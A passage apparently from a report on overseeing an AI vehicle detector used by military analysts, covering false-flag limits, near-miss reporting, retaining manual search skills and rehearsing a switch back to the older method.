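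Reports from users can also show that the original limit rested on a wrong assumption. The 10% limit was set by assuming that analysts need six minutes to rule out a wrong flag. If they need ten, the 20 analyst hours available each day cover only 120 wrong flags, and the limit falls to 6%. If the team then treats 12% as unacceptable and still tolerates 40 lost hours before it learns of a failure, the earlier formula gives 182 checks a day instead of 102.

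Near misses should be recorded alongside incidents that cause harm. If a pilot notices at the last moment that a "launcher" flagged by the detector is an ambulance, nobody is hurt, but the detector has made the same error as in a fatal strike. Tradewind AI recommends adding near misses to a shared incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. People will report them only if it is safe to do so, and the Ministry of Defence requires a culture in which staff of any rank can raise problems with an AI system.

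### Keeping the skills that the fallback needs

The plan for the faulty cameras depended on analysts still being able to search footage by eye. After a year of only accepting or rejecting flags, they may be much worse at it. If they recognise 65% of the vehicles in the footage they search, down from 84%, and still have time for only a quarter of the footage, they will find 16% of all the vehicles instead of 21%.

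Staff turnover makes this worse. If a third of the analysts leave each year, only about 30% of those who worked without the detector will still be there after three years. Newer analysts may never have learned the old method.

Paragraph 129 of JSP 936 says it is essential that training include situations that "trigger reversionary ways of working", meaning a return to the older method. The American toolkit recommends monitoring for loss of skill. Neither sets a schedule for practising the older method. Some managers are instead pushing staff to use AI more. One American official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn the tool. Staff would keep more of the old skill if they first drafted the product without AI.

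If analysts spend one shift a month searching random footage without seeing the detector's flags, they keep their skills and also find vehicles that the detector missed. The team can use those results to estimate the detector's recall.

The headquarters should also rehearse the whole switch without warning, because the old software may no longer have a licence, or the footage may now go only to the detector. If it takes six hours to get analysts working again, the plan for withdrawal has to cover those six hours.
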